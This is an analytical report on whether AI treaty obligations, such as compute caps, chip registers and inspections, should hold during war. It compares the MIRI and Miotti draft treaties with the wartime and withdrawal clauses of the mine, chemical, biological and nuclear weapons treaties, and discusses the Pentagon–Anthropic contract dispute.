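# Should an AI Treaty's Limits on Development Bind States at War?

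## What an absolute wartime clause does, and why AI obligations are a harder case

An absolute wartime clause is treaty wording that leaves no exception for war, usually the phrase "never under any circumstances". The treaties banning biological weapons, chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all open their list of prohibitions with this phrase or a near copy. More recently, researchers have proposed treaties on general-purpose AI, which Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* defines as models and systems able to do many kinds of task in different settings. Such a treaty might cap the size of training runs, set up registers of chips or restrict deployment. Armed forces want the same models and chips, so drafters have to decide what each duty requires once a party is at war, and they could borrow the phrase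 from the weapons treaties.

### The wording in five weapons treaties

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, and one of its parties, Ukraine, has had to fight a full-scale invasion while subject to it. Under Article 1(1), each state party "undertakes never under any circumstances" to use the mines; to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer them; or to help or encourage anyone else to do any of this. The drafters took the quoted phrase verbatim from the Chemical Weapons Convention (Human Rights Watch 2025), and it has an established meaning in international law.

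| Treaty | Opening words | Acts that the opening words cover | Notice a state must give to leave | Effect of war on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | "never in any circumstances" | Develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, retain | Three months | None stated |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1992) | "never under any circumstances" | Develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer, use, prepare to use, assist | 90 days | None stated |
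| Ottawa Convention (1997) | "never under any circumstances" | Use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer, assist | Six months | Exit waits for the end of the conflict |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | "never under any circumstances" | As in Ottawa | Six months | Exit waits for the end of the conflict |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | "never under any circumstances" | Develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, receive, use, threaten to use, assist, seek help, host | 12 months | Exit waits until the state is in no armed conflict |

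The biological treaty's list does not include use because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited it, and the convention supplements the Protocol, according to the UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Protocol's history helps to explain the absolute phrase. Many states joined it with reservations (statements by which a joining state exempts itself from part of a treaty) that kept a right to answer a gas attack with gas, so for them it amounted to a promise not to use gas first.

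The phrase "never under any circumstances" rules out that reply. In the Lieber Institute's *The Disarmament Treaties Prohibiting Anti-Personnel Mines and Cluster Munitions* (2025), the legal scholar Stuart Casey-Maslen explains that a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must keep complying when another state invades it, even if the invader has used chemical weapons against it. The same is true of anti-personnel mines under the Ottawa Convention.

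The phrase removes excuses that rest on circumstances without widening what the treaty bans, so a drafter can use absolute words even when the prohibition is quite narrow. *Anti-personnel mines* (2025), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quotes Ottawa's definition, which covers a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A mine that only a vehicle sets off is therefore outside the ban in both war and peace. Article 3 separately lets parties keep a few anti-personnel mines to train people in clearing them.

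### Two things "war-proof" can mean

People who call a treaty "war-proof" may have either of two properties in mind, and a draft can have one without the other.

A rule can be absolute in the sense that it contains no wartime exception, as with Article 1 of the Ottawa landmine treaty. Military necessity, the claim that an act is needed to defeat the enemy, excuses breaking a rule only where the rule allows for it, so it cannot excuse a breach of Article 1.

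The other is that the treaty prevents states from escaping their obligations during a war. States do this mainly by withdrawing, which means leaving the treaty altogether, usually after a period of notice, or by suspending it, which means not performing it for a time while remaining a party. Ottawa's Article 20 gives every party a right to withdraw, on six months' notice and with a full explanation of its reasons. But if the state is fighting when the six months run out, Article 20(3) says that "the withdrawal shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict".

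A war delays a state's withdrawal only if the state is fighting it when the notice period ends. Suppose a state gives notice on 1 January and the period ends on 1 July. If war breaks out on 1 June and is still going on 1 July, the convention binds the state until the war ends. If the war starts on 1 August, the state has already left. Casey-Maslen points out that a civil war also delays withdrawal.

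Article 19 bans reservations, so a state cannot write its own wartime exception as it joins. The convention has no provision on suspension, and lawyers have had to infer the answer from the rest of the text. Human Rights Watch reads Article 1, the delay in Article 20, the preamble and the ban on reservations together and concludes that no party may suspend during a conflict. The international lawyer Robert Kolb argues in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that a state that may leave entirely may also take the smaller step of suspending, but only on the conditions that govern leaving. On his reading, a wartime suspension is postponed until the end of the war rather than void. Ukraine's declaration of July 2025 that it was suspending the convention tested both readings.

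The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no wartime exception and no reservations to its articles. But a party may leave on 90 days' notice, and nothing in the text delays the exit if the party is at war. A state attacked in January could be out by the end of April, although the older ban on using chemical weapons would still apply to it. No state has ever left. Casey-Maslen expects any attempt to meet strong resistance, because one state's possession of chemical weapons is a potential threat to the others.

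The nuclear treaty is stricter on exit. Under Article 17 of the ICRC's text of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must then wait 12 months, and longer if it is at war when they end. Ottawa delays exit until the end of "the armed conflict", while the nuclear treaty binds a state until it is no longer party to "an armed conflict". On its face, the nuclear treaty's wording also covers a state that goes straight from one war into another. The nuclear treaty has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

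Much of arms control has neither property. In the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START), the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear forces. Either side could leave on six months' notice under the same "supreme interests" formula, and a war would not have delayed its exit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest existing agreement to the limits on AI that the paper considers.

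An unlimited term cannot replace either property. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union had an unlimited term. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with commentary, notes that the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance.

Even Ottawa's delay on exit applies only to states that are fighting when their notice expires, so a state that foresees a war early enough can lawfully leave before it starts. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all withdrew in 2025 out of fear of Russia, and Kolb regards their exits as effective because they were at peace.

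### What AI duties would attach to

Training is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a student's question or to sort through satellite images. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it use more computation on each answer, so a cap on training alone does not cap what the model can do.

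Compute is the computing capacity that training and inference both use, and chips that finish a training run can do inference the next day. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At full speed, one such chip would need around 3,200 years to do 10^26 operations, and a hundred thousand would need about twelve days. The actual time would be somewhat longer, since large clusters never run at their rated peak.

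A dual-use technology has both military and civilian uses. Arms control is still possible for many of them, including nuclear technology. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), AI differs because the same models, training techniques and hardware serve both purposes, whereas nuclear facilities and flows of material give inspectors something physical to check.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this more exact by placing dual-use technologies on two scales, which *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies to AI. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely it is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more, and they may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty, such as which other weapons a state is using.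 Control is therefore most likely to succeed when a technology is easy to distinguish and not integrated. *The Manhattan Trap* places general-purpose AI near the opposite end of both scales and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that control of a narrower target, the development of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has better prospects and could succeed even where the trade-off between transparency and security is not ideal.

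### The argument under examination

The case against putting the Ottawa phrase into an AI treaty runs as follows.

1. Absolute clauses work because the banned thing is discrete, stigmatised and of limited military value.
2. AI training, compute and deployment are none of these.
3. So states will refuse an absolute clause, break it or interpret it away.

The argument has a gap. For (3) to follow, "because" in (1) has to mean "only because". If the three traits merely help, an absolute clause might still hold without them, for some other reason. "Work" could also mean either that states join or that they obey once they are at war. Ottawa had 165 parties before the five withdrawals, which is a good record of getting states to join. That number is little evidence that states obey in wartime, because most of those parties have not had to fight a war like Ukraine's.

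Premise (1) has respectable support. Two of the four conditions that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists as favouring arms control come close to it: clear lines between prohibited and permitted weapons, and a "perceived horribleness" greater than the weapon's military value. Mines fit well enough, since they can be defined in one sentence and are widely seen as inhumane. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 2023, on the figures in the ICRC's article, and the ICRC (2025) describes a consensus, now fracturing, that made the mine "a symbol of inhumanity". As for military value, *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes chemical and biological weapons as unreliable, difficult to control and often less effective than conventional arms.

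Some facts fit premise (1) poorly. Casey-Maslen defends the mine ban but grants that mines have real military utility, though it is tactical rather than strategic. On this account, the parties knowingly gave up an advantage out of concern for civilians. The nuclear treaty applies the absolute phrase to the most powerful weapons, although no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The stigma may also be partly a product of the ban. The campaign group Article 36 credits the mine treaty with stigmatising mines, and if that is right, the lack of a stigma at drafting matters less than premise (1) suggests. The step on whether the restricted thing can be put under an absolute ban tests this premise.

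Premise (2) makes one claim about three different objects. A training run above a stated size is an event with a beginning and an end. A stock of chips is physical property that an inspector can count. Deployment may be no more than an officer opening a program on an existing network. The premise could hold for one of these and fail for another. *The Tragedy of Productivity* rates AI's strategic importance as "extreme" in both the military and the economic domain, but this is a qualitative judgement of AI as a whole and does not separate the three. This report therefore lists what a treaty would restrict and what armed forces would still want in a war, then considers whether each object can support a ban. It also examines exceptions and the choice between process and outcome obligations, to see whether a differently written duty would escape the premise even if the object itself does not.

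Premise (3) is a prediction about how governments behave. Refusal to join has the most obvious motive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which favours arms control, records the common criticism that arms control compromises a nation's security. Kolb wonders whether strict exit rules might themselves discourage states from joining treaties on the conduct of war, for fear of fighting at a disadvantage against an enemy that never signed. Breach and creative interpretation come later, once a party is under attack, and the step on judging claims of military necessity and self-defence tests them. The prediction should probably also include lawful withdrawal before the fighting starts, since five parties to the Ottawa Convention chose that route. The step on alternatives considers whether a different wartime clause would keep more states in an AI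 treaty, and the worked draft tests the whole prediction against a war.

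## Listing what an AI treaty would restrict and what armed forces would still want in a war

Whether an absolute wartime clause suits an AI treaty depends on what the treaty forbids. One of the most detailed drafts comes in two versions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns at the start that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by MIRI's technical governance team in November 2025, has longer notes. Both versions have fifteen articles and the same numerical limits. Neither has a clause on what happens to the parties' duties when they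 go to war.

### The duties in the MIRI draft

Article I forbids each party to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence "by any means". Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI concedes that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft relies on limits on computation. Article II presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond those limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A defence ministry that trained an oversized model to plan supply convoys would fall under that presumption.

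Article IV bars parties from carrying out or permitting a training run above 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the size of the largest runs of 2025, unless the treaty's technical body authorises it. A tighter cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of a finished model. MIRI aims this cap mainly at models that predate the treaty. By its count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft leaves those models in use because developers have released many of them for anyone to download, and inspectors could not recall the copies.

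A party may train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but it must report the run beforehand and open its code and data to the treaty's staff. It does not have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP.

Article V requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Each party must file a register of these clusters within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. MIRI chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a party that cheats would gain little from a smaller one. Under Article VII, monitors use cameras, power measurements and on-site inspectors to check what the declared chips are doing. If they cannot confirm that the chips are doing nothing forbidden,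 the owner has to switch the chips off.

Two more duties guard against evasion. Article VIII bans or controls some research, including work on training across many small, scattered clusters and on more efficient AI chips. Article X provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours and may face up to 20 such visits a year.

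The two versions differ mostly in who decides.

| | Web version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council; most decisions by majority | The United States and China at first; decisions by consensus |
| Permission to train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Silence from the treaty's agency for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
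| Research covered | Any improvement to the methods behind leading models, and AI research outside machine learning | Only research that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
| Vote for a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Who sees the details of a declared training run | The agency, which tells other parties only if it finds a violation | The technical body, which passes everything to the United States and China |

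The paper's version depends heavily on peace between the United States and China. If they were at war with each other, their council could decide nothing. Each could block an inspection of its own territory and stop the other's mid-sized training runs by refusing to sign. Each would also have an up-to-date list of where the other keeps its large clusters. MIRI sees an advantage in gathering chips into a few places because other states can then disable them more easily, but so can an enemy with missiles. The web version would work better in such a war because no single state can block a vote, but the inspected state still has to approve the people on the inspection team.

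### What the draft provides for war

Since neither version makes an exception for war, a lawyer could fairly read the caps as continuing through one. But omitting an exception is weaker than Ottawa's wording. The phrase "by any means" in Article I bars a party from building superintelligence with a technique the drafters did not foresee, but it does not address a party that builds it because an enemy is winning. A government could also invoke an excuse from general international law, such as necessity, because nothing in the draft rules it out.

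A few provisions come close to addressing war. A party may move chips in an emergency for "safety or security reasons" and report the move afterwards, so it could evacuate a data centre about to come under fire. Article VII allows lighter checks at sites that matter to national security. MIRI expects, in the paper's notes, that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want their data centres monitored at all. It says someone must still check them, perhaps with more automated methods and less access for foreigners.

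One promise in the paper's appendices is clearly about hostilities. Appendix C outlines steps toward the full agreement, starting with a joint declaration by the United States and China. In that declaration, they would adopt a policy of "no first use" of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Either state could still respond in kind if attacked first, as many states believe they may under the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas.

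Some of the peacetime rules would produce odd results in a war, most seriously the rule on switching chips off. If fighting drives the inspectors out of a country, the monitors can no longer vouch for its chips, and Article VII would then require their owners to power them down. An army that ran its models on those chips would lose them just when it needed them. It would probably mind this much more than the cap on training, although the cap is the part of the draft that gets the attention. Article V also forbids parties from destroying AI chips without oversight, so a retreating army that blew up a data centre to keep it from the enemy would violate the treaty. If the enemy bombed the data centre instead, the wrecked chips would still count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

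Article XII of the draft lets a party take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the limits. The target can be a party to the treaty or an outsider. The permitted actions range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the party taking them must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop. MIRI's *Summary* presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict by giving frightened states an alternative to attacking, but it accepts narrow strikes if other methods fail.

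Suppose that State A bombs a data centre in State B under Article XII, on evidence that B disputes. The article also forbids B to retaliate or to treat the strike as aggression. If B complies, the treaty stays in force. If B retaliates, two parties to the treaty are at war, and it is unclear under the text whether B must keep updating the register that A used to choose its target, whether B must still admit inspectors who report to A, or whether A's own training cap still holds. Article XII forbids using a Protective Action for "broader military objectives", but once the war has started, a strike on B's data centre might both stop a forbidden training run and cripple B's army. The council is supposed to review whether each strike was justified, but in the paper's version, A could block a finding against itself if A were the United States or China.

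Many treaties have no provisions on war, and this causes no problems. The omission is harder to defend in a treaty that authorises air strikes on its own members. The draft needs at least a sentence on which duties continue between parties that have exchanged fire.

Withdrawal does not fill the gap. Article XV lets a party leave on 12 months' notice, using the same "supreme interests" formula as START and the nuclear treaty. Unlike under the Ottawa Convention, war does not delay the exit. But during those 12 months the departing state must send its covered clusters out of the country or make them permanently inoperable, and other states may still take Protective Actions against it afterward. On paper this is a higher barrier than Ottawa's, because a state at war would have to give up the computers that run its models, but I expect the opposite effect in practice.

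 A state under attack has little reason to leave lawfully when it could keep its chips and simply stop complying.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice instead of MIRI's twelve. In its scenario, a state outside the treaty buys enough chips to match the leading parties and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties need to be free of the treaty's limits by then if they are to stay ahead. On that reasoning, if a party gave twelve months' notice, an enemy could finish its data centre and use it for eight months before the party could lawfully respond.

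### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, set the line at the same 10^24 FLOP. Its Article II has each party prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above it. Because the article includes the word "military", no government could claim that its defence programmes were outside the ban, a point that MIRI's text leaves to inference.

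Miotti's cap covers "possession and use", which makes it much broader than MIRI's. It applies to models that already exist, so armed forces would have to give up nearly every leading model they now run, as well as forgoing new ones. MIRI's cap would let a party at war keep fighting with the models it had.

Miotti's draft does not authorise force, and parties report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. A party can withdraw on six months' notice under the "supreme interests" formula. Like MIRI's draft, Miotti's has no wartime clause.

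### What armed forces already take from civilian AI

The clearest recent evidence comes from the United States, where the Pentagon announced contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which sell general-purpose models to the public. Since 2022 it has also bought cloud computing for both unclassified and secret work from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, under contracts with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. These arrangements complicate MIRI's lighter checks at sensitive sites, which work best if a military data centre is a separate building. If a ministry rents capacity in a commercial data centre, inspectors have to decide whether to treat the whole site as sensitive or none of it.

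In a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon sought the freedom to put the company's models to any lawful use. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's opinion.

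The courts have split. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the Pentagon's measures in a parallel case, finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling still let the Pentagon stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). In November Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

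For someone drafting a treaty, what the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about matters more than who won. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, describes two complaints in the appeals court's opinion. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and there was a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing overseas military operation. Both complaints concern the use of a finished model. The Pentagon was also willing to stop using Claude altogether, which suggests that it expected other companies' models to do the job.

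MIRI's draft would not have restricted either of the uses that Anthropic refused. An army could use an existing model to control autonomous weapons and still comply with every article, as long as it ran the model on declared chips and the monitors could do their work.

The dispute is only a rough guide to how a government would treat a treaty. A supplier's terms restrict one army but not its rivals, whereas a treaty also binds any rival that has joined, so a ministry might reasonably refuse a supplier's terms and accept a treaty. But the appeals court's majority held that weighing the risks was a matter for the President and the Secretary of War. Officials who have just won that point against an American company may be reluctant to concede it to an international inspector.

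### Running, adapting and training

Armed forces may want to run existing general-purpose AI models, adapt them with their own data, and train new frontier models (those at or beyond the current leading edge). The MIRI draft treats these three activities very differently.

The treaty mostly does not restrict running AI models. MIRI's reason was that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. A drafter today would have to make that judgement again about much stronger models. If the drafter reached a different conclusion, the treaty would have to restrict running models too, which would conflict with the use that the Pentagon has just gone to court over.

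Most adaptation would also be legal. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If an army trained a model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of its own reports, it would use about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, well below the 10^22 at which reporting begins. It would need roughly 170 billion tokens to reach the ban at 10^23. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the results, can use far more computation, so the most ambitious adaptations might reach the limits.

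Secrecy is the greater difficulty with adapting. For a run above 10^22 FLOP, the paper's version requires the party to report all the training data and get approval from US and Chinese inspectors. An army that wanted to train a model on intercepted messages or drone footage would have to show them to foreign inspectors, some of whom might come from the enemy's allies.

Training a new frontier model is the only thing armed forces would want in a war that the draft clearly forbids, and a belligerent could probably fight a short war without it. The models it already has stay legal, and a large training run would compete for the chips that run them. Extra capacity takes months to build. Fitting a new model into military systems also takes time; the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days just to remove one. A state with large clusters could exceed the cap much faster than that, but a new model would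 be of little use to the people fighting if it arrived after the ceasefire.

In a long war, a freeze on development could leave an army with outdated AI. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, before OpenAI had released ChatGPT. An army that had frozen its models that day would still have been using the AI of early 2022 in July 2025, when Ukraine declared that it was suspending the mine ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so if only the leading side stopped training, it could lose its advantage within the first year of a war.

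A state at war that respected the cap would have a motive to break the research ban instead. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the cap would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. The research behind such gains needs few people and little hardware, and is harder for inspectors to find than a data centre.

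How badly a belligerent wants a new frontier model therefore depends a good deal on its enemy. If both sides are parties to the treaty and can still see each other's clusters, neither needs a new model just to keep up. If the enemy never joined, or the monitors have left, the training cap becomes a greater disadvantage with each month of fighting. But a belligerent needs to run models from the first day, whoever its enemy is. Belligerents would therefore first resist an absolute clause over monitoring, because that is where the draft can interrupt the running of models, and would probably resist the training cap later.

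| Duty in the MIRI draft | Running existing models | Adapting them | Training new frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | Little effect on today's models | Little effect | Forbids the end point |
| Caps of 10^24 FLOP for training and 10^23 for post-training | No effect | Allows most adaptation, blocks the largest runs | Forbids it; the cost grows in a long war |
| Reporting from 10^22 FLOP | No effect | Exposes military data in larger runs | Allows only runs below the cap |
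| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents declared and monitored | Reveals locations; chips go off if monitoring fails | Same | Makes a secret run harder |
| Research bans | Hold back more efficient chips | Hold back some new training methods | Close off the main way round the cap |
| Challenge inspections | Bring foreigners into military sites | Same, with a risk to secret data | Could expose a forbidden run |

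## Testing whether the restricted thing can carry an absolute ban

An AI treaty would restrict things as different as a building full of chips and a program on an officer's laptop, and an absolute ban might suit one but not the other. Four tests help a drafter judge which things it suits. Distinguishability and integration, the two scales introduced earlier, affect whether states can check each other's compliance. Military value and stigma affect whether a state will still want to comply when it is losing a war.

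| Test | How to judge it | What goes wrong in a war if the thing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Ask whether an outsider could tell a violation from lawful activity, and how much access that would take | Each side suspects the other of cheating, and the clause restrains only the honest one |
| Integration | Count the military and civilian jobs that depend on the thing, and list what else an inspector would see | States shut inspectors out to protect unrelated secrets |
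| Military value | Look at past wars for its effect on the outcome, its cost to the user and the available substitutes | Compliance costs lives or territory, so the government looks for a way out |
| Stigma | Watch how accused violators respond; denial suggests a stigma and open justification suggests none | A violation costs the state little with its allies or its own public |

### Vaynman and Volpe's study of 24 technologies

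*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from a trade-off in arms control. An agreement has to give each side enough information to catch violations, but inspectors who see a lot may also learn where the other side is vulnerable. Low distinguishability means inspectors need to see more, and high integration means each visit reveals more.

They judged distinguishability on four attributes. The first was physical difference. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but many biological agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses. The other three were whether developers reach the military version by a different route, whether armed forces deploy it in recognisable patterns, and how quickly a state could convert the civilian version. They judged integration by how many tasks the technology performs and how cheap each extra unit is, and graded it separately for the armed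 forces and the civilian economy. Every grade was either high or low. When a technology's attributes pointed in different directions, they weighed them case by case.

The study covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. To check for omissions, Vaynman and Volpe went through every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed grade over time, so the 24 produce 29 episodes.

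| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Best prospects. 2 episodes, both with agreements: long-range rockets since 1970 and space technology before 1970 | Detection problem. 6 episodes: agreements on chemical, nuclear and early biological technology; none on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| High integration | Disclosure problem. 16 episodes, including ships, aircraft and artillery, all with some agreement, though victors imposed three of them on defeated states | "Dead zone". 5 episodes: one agreement, on biological technology since 1953; none on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or space technology since 1970 |

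Warships show how states can limit a widely used technology. Battleships had heavy guns, thick armour and powerful engines, and shipyards built them differently from merchant vessels. In 1922 the great naval powers agreed at Washington to cap the tonnage of their largest ships, and in 1930 they extended the limits at London. Neither treaty provided for inspections, because each navy could rely on its own intelligence service to see what the others were building.

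Anti-satellite weapons were harder to ban. In the 1960s American intelligence was good at working out what Soviet satellites were for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept strategic weapons out of orbit without any verification clause. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both superpowers used satellites for much more than before. Talks on a ban failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted it was civilian, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this, and the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much. Hostility between the superpowers cannot fully explain the failures, since in 1987 they agreed to intrusive inspections of missiles.

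Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses and is mostly separate from other technology, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they had only nuclear secrets in mind. States later accepted regular inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

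Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. The boundary of the dead zone is less certain than these counts suggest. Chemical technology and biological technology since 1953 have the same grades: military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, armed forces make little use of the technology, and industry uses it widely. Yet only the biological case is placed in the dead zone. The visible difference between them is that the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the biological treaty has none, which is the outcome the zones are supposed to predict.

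The Biological Weapons Convention, the only agreement in the dead zone, contains an absolute ban. States promised "never in any circumstances" to make biological weapons, although nobody could verify the promise, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining. A treaty can therefore place an absolute ban on a technology that fails the first two tests, but other states may not discover a violation for years.

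### The prediction for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will probably look the same from outside, and the evidence of a system's purpose will be in its code. Inspectors would have to see that code, but states would refuse for fear of exposing all the other weapons and products that rely on similar AI.

This is an extrapolation, because the study's rules would exclude most of what an AI treaty restricts. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, technologies that only support or improve weapons, and means of production. They point out that states have never signed agreements to limit these technologies, most of which would belong in the dead zone. But they say that states had little to gain from limiting them, so the absence of treaties is weak evidence that such treaties are impossible.

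Their advice for technologies in the dead zone is to regulate behaviour rather than possession, because other states can observe an action's effects without inspecting anyone's computers. They acknowledge that this lets states respond only after the damage is done. Responding afterwards may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a port, but it would be useless against superintelligence if MIRI is right about the danger, because nobody would be left to respond.

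Rules on behaviour also have a poor record in wartime. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reviews historical attempts at arms control. Early in the twentieth century, states tried to allow submarines and bombers while forbidding certain targets. Belligerents held back at first, then found the limits impractical and attacked the forbidden targets too. Complete bans, such as those on gas and blinding lasers, have mostly done better because their requirements are clear to everyone. The drafter of an AI treaty faces a choice between a rule on use, which states can observe but tend to abandon in war, and a ban on possession, which is clearer but harder to check.

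### Military value and the 1996 mine study

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states want to control it. States weigh that value against the weapon's "perceived horribleness", which includes the danger it poses to political stability as well as the injuries it causes. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states that have them keep them because they are so effective.

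Governments often assert military value without measuring it, as they did with the anti-personnel mine. At a Red Cross meeting in January 1994, military experts from several governments all agreed that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. Nobody had published a study of what mines had achieved in war, so the Red Cross commissioned one. Its main writer was Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance.

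The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996) reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which the mines had played a major role in the outcome. At best they had marginal tactical value, and only if an army kept the minefield under constant observation and fire, which was not always possible. Infantry had sometimes walked through minefields and accepted the losses. The mines also injured the troops who laid them and restricted their later movement. Fences, sensors and direct fire could serve some of the same purposes. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed the study's conclusions in a personal capacity.

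A sceptical defence ministry could reasonably have discounted the result. The ICRC had called for a total ban in February 1994, two years before it convened the officers who wrote the conclusions, and the study drew only on open sources. The study also had narrower implications than its title suggests, because the officers accepted that anti-tank mines were useful and that irregular forces could benefit greatly from using anti-personnel mines indiscriminately. Five parties to the Ottawa Convention have since decided that they may want anti-personnel mines.

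Blagden's approach is still a good one for drafting an AI treaty. A drafter can ask whether the restricted thing has changed the outcome of a war, what disadvantages it has for the army that uses it, and what could replace it. The Pentagon was ready to drop Claude, but that does not show that an army could do without general-purpose models altogether.

### How gas became taboo

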